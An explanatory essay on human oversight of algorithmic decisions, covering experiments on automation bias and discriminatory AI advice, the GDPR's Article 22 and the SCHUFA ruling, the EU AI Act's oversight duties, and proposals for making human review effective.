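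One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one. The AI was perfectly accurate, so the right action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced at least one. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

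| | Two, four or six actions | One action |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first nine rounds | No significant difference between the three groups | Higher |
| Time to decide | No significant difference between the three groups | Shorter |
| Feeling of responsibility for the crash | No significant difference between the three groups | Lower |

Participants with one action also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. They could reject the action but did so in only about 3% of decisions, and the other groups rejected all their options even less often. The number of options did not significantly affect how responsible participants thought the developer was. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility, since the abstract reports no change but the results include a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

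Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. The benefit is limited, however, because narrowing six options to two or four did not measurably improve accuracy, which rose only when people had no choice left.

The final round also makes the ratings hard to interpret, because the questionnaire didn't separate feelings about that round's crash from feelings about earlier ones. No participant could have prevented the final crash, so those with six buttons had no more influence over it than those with one. If people were rating only that crash, those with several buttons felt more responsible merely because they seemed to have a choice. But they may also have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided, in which case their feelings were more accurate.

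The experiment measured how responsible participants felt in a simulation. They weren't trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk. The results can't show who is responsible when a real drone crashes, because an operator may feel guilty about something she couldn't prevent or feel no guilt about something she could. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", options that make no difference.

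Sterz and colleagues describe a related method, conformal prediction, in which a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. The more certain the classifier is, the fewer answers it proposes. If the set has one answer, the system acts alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this restriction made people and software together more accurate. The person's choice is real, but she can't pick the right answer if it isn't in the set, and whoever chose 95% is responsible for accepting that risk.

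### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

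The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation can add an employee who approves everything. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring human involvement to be meaningful and not a "token gesture". Green reports that, under some official guidance, regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This is a poor test because a good reviewer will rarely reject an accurate algorithm's outputs, and a firm could lower its agreement rate by telling staff to reject a few more cases.

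Adding an employee to an automated decision can also deprive an applicant of information. The GDPR's specific right to learn about the logic behind an automated decision applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people will learn "not much" about the many decisions that have some human involvement.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

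The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have rights only against the lender, even though only the agency could explain the score.

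A bank official's signature therefore doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies, and SCHUFA can't avoid the article just because the bank sends the refusal letter. The court didn't specify how much influence the score must have. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores. The case is less clear for a bank that refuses 70, because its loan officers may have found independent reasons for many of those refusals.

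The law on compensation is weaker. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who claim damages, but later withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues report criticism that the proposal excluded systems in which a person played a role, which would have given firms another reason to claim they had a human in the loop.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem through the design of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. According to Baum and Laux, lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve decisions before they take effect, whereas Article 14 requires a prepared supervisor who can correct the system. An organisation can therefore comply with one article without complying with the other.

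The first paragraph of Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second defines the aim of this oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third requires developers to build oversight measures into the system where feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to their conditions for effective oversight.

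| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour | Knowledge |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knowledge and self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Influence and self-control |
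| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop with a button or similar procedure | Influence and self-control |

Clause (a) is so general that a developer could claim to meet it with a long manual. Clause (b) names only one psychological problem, although Sterz and colleagues note that tiredness, low motivation and other biases matter too. Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

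Clause (c) concerns the system's output, but the list never mentions its input, which Sterz and colleagues consider a gap. Workers at the Allegheny hotline, for example, could look up the original records. Without that access, they would have had less reason to doubt a wrong score, however well they understood it.

Clause (d) lets the overseer reject an output but doesn't require rejecting it to be as easy as approving it. Clause (e), on stopping the system, suits robots better than credit scoring. Stopping a robot arm prevents an injury, but if a bank stops its scoring system and has no other way to decide, people are left waiting for loans.

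The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. The second person helps only if she works independently. If each of two checkers misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4%. If they miss the same ones because both trust the software, both will still miss 20%.

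Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This matters because a developer who supplies an override button can't also give a clerk the time or standing to use it. The duties, and the fines for breaching them, fall on organisations and not on individual overseers. This sensibly protects overseers from being scapegoated under public law, but their employers can still discipline them.

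None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

European standards bodies are supposed to turn the general duties into technical standards, and a system that meets those standards will be presumed to comply with the law. Sterz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this work was at an early stage, and the Commission later cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponing the duties. A court could still find that nobody could effectively oversee a system that met the standards, so judges will need some idea of what "effectively" means.

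### Rules that assume an ability people may lack

Ben Green, who co-wrote the bail studies with Yiling Chen, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for meaningful human input. He argues that all three approaches assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't do this reliably.

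His evidence includes the automation bias and poor overrides described earlier, as well as failures outside the laboratory. In London, police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions often departed from risk scores, mainly to detain people the tool would have released, and their departures were often harsher for Black defendants. Green accepts that the Allegheny workers did better, but treats them as an exception.

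He also finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores as a way to improve sentencing, then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without them. There is no point in showing judges scores that may never change a sentence. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a court that wants this improvement has to decide whether the scores are good enough to change them.

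His more serious charge is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it to critics as only a "second opinion". An agency can also blame the person who made the decision when something goes wrong. Better reviewers wouldn't fully solve this problem. A very accurate system for watching a city's residents might still violate their rights, and careful checking of each match would make the system harder to oppose.

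The survey covers what governments wrote, so it doesn't show what they would have done without these rules. Some agencies might have abandoned a doubtful algorithm if they couldn't point to human oversight, while others might have used it with no reviewer, as Michigan did. Green gives good examples of officials using oversight as an excuse, but he doesn't show how often oversight was the reason a system went ahead. His criticism is limited to people who judge individual outputs as they appear, and doesn't apply in the same way to audits of many past decisions.

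### Overseers who knew the advice was discriminatory

Much of Green's evidence came from lay people, so professionals might do better. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

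The researchers first recruited 528 ordinary people to act as job and loan applicants. The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also played a game in which they received money, saw it triple, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" kind used applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

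Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 were randomly assigned to decide alone, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic one. The AI graded each applicant and showed how much each characteristic contributed to the grade. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose solved more sums or returned more money.

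The researchers also told the professionals with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These professionals were still as likely to follow its advice as others were to follow the fair AI's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. Before choosing, the professionals had rated nationality as more important than gender, and people in each country tended to prefer compatriots, so they may have been more willing to override the AI on nationality.

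In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission group behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". That is consistent with "equally likely" if the recommendations influenced choices only somewhat, but it makes the result harder to explain as simple obedience to a machine. Some people probably let biased advice through because they didn't mind it, and some overrode fair advice because they preferred other applicants.

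The payments may have contributed. The generic banking model was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' tests (91.7% compared with 84.5%), so professionals who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. Participants earned nothing extra for being fair, which limits what the experiment can show about overseers whose only job is to prevent discrimination. But their incentives resembled those of a manager whose firm rewards her for good hires. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

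The "fair" label also needs some caution, because removing gender from a model doesn't remove everything associated with it. The fair AI still used income, which may differ between men and women. Even so, changing the AI reduced gender bias, while warning professionals about a biased AI did not solve the problem. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer guidance on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of results, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

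### Designing for fallible overseers

Green would keep human oversight only where an agency can show that the oversight works. Under his proposal, an agency must first explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, he asks how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgement. He would leave the decision to people alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement. A trustworthy algorithm can do most of the decision-making when little judgement is needed. In the mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless tests show that it improves their decisions.

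Those tests would begin in a laboratory with lay people and continue with the professionals who will use the system, and monitoring would follow the launch. The agency would then have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

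The result of these tests can depend on whether officials using an algorithm are compared with officials alone or with the algorithm alone. Suppose officials working alone get 150 of 1,000 cases wrong, the algorithm alone gets 100 wrong, and the two together get 120 wrong. Green wants evidence both that the algorithm helps people and that people can oversee it. This arrangement would fail the second requirement, because the officials make the algorithm's results worse. But if the law doesn't allow the algorithm to decide alone, rejecting the arrangement would return the agency to 150 mistakes. It would be better to approve it as a way of helping officials, and to forbid the agency from presenting them as a safeguard against the algorithm.

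Elected bodies make mistakes too. Australian ministers approved Robodebt, though they relied on misleading information. Publishing the method beforehand might have exposed the averaging, but voters who wanted savings from welfare might have supported it anyway. Public approval makes leaders answer for a system, but it doesn't guarantee that the system treats an unpopular minority fairly.

Johann Laux, Baum's co-author, agrees that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, but concludes that the law should plan for this instead of giving up on them, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". Democracies guard against unwise or dishonest office-holders by requiring them to give reasons, dividing power among several people and letting courts review their decisions. Laux would apply similar principles to people who oversee AI. A bank might rotate its overseers, make them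 record their reasons, and have a second group check a sample of their decisions.

This answers Green's claim that oversight rules assume too much of individuals, but not his complaint that oversight makes bad systems look respectable. An elaborate structure of reviewers might make them look even more respectable. It also costs money, and a second group that shares the first group's preferences would add little. In the hiring experiment, a panel of Germans checking other Germans' decisions might have approved the same preference for German applicants.

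Sterz and colleagues defend oversight by setting a higher standard for it. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if she has influence, knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions". The first three make her morally responsible, and the fourth means that she also wants to do the job properly. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could have the necessary knowledge and influence and use them to reject good applicants. They note that Article 14 barely addresses intentions, the gap that the hiring experiment exposed.

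They also warn of role conflict when a manager must both choose the best candidates and prevent unfairness. The only way to correct the AI may be to interview people who look weaker on paper. Giving the fairness check to a colleague who doesn't have to fill the vacancy would reduce the conflict.

The four conditions don't refute Green, because an overseer who can't recognise mistakes lacks sufficient knowledge by definition. They tell an organisation what to look for when oversight fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) connects effectiveness more directly to results, defining it by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If $d$, $r$ and $w$ are the corresponding shares, she prevents

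$$d \times r \times w$$

of the harmful errors. Suppose half of the errors leave some visible sign, she recognises 60% of those, and her intervention works 80% of the time. She then prevents 24 of every 100. Any harm from her own mistaken interventions has to come off that figure, so if she also turns 10 sound decisions into equally harmful ones, the net benefit is 14.

A training course that raised her recognition rate from 60% to 70% would let her prevent 28 errors instead of 24. If the developer redesigned the screen so that 80% of the errors were visible, she would prevent about 38 without any training. She can work harder at recognising errors, but the developer determines how many she can see, and the way the deployer arranges her work largely determines how many she can still correct.
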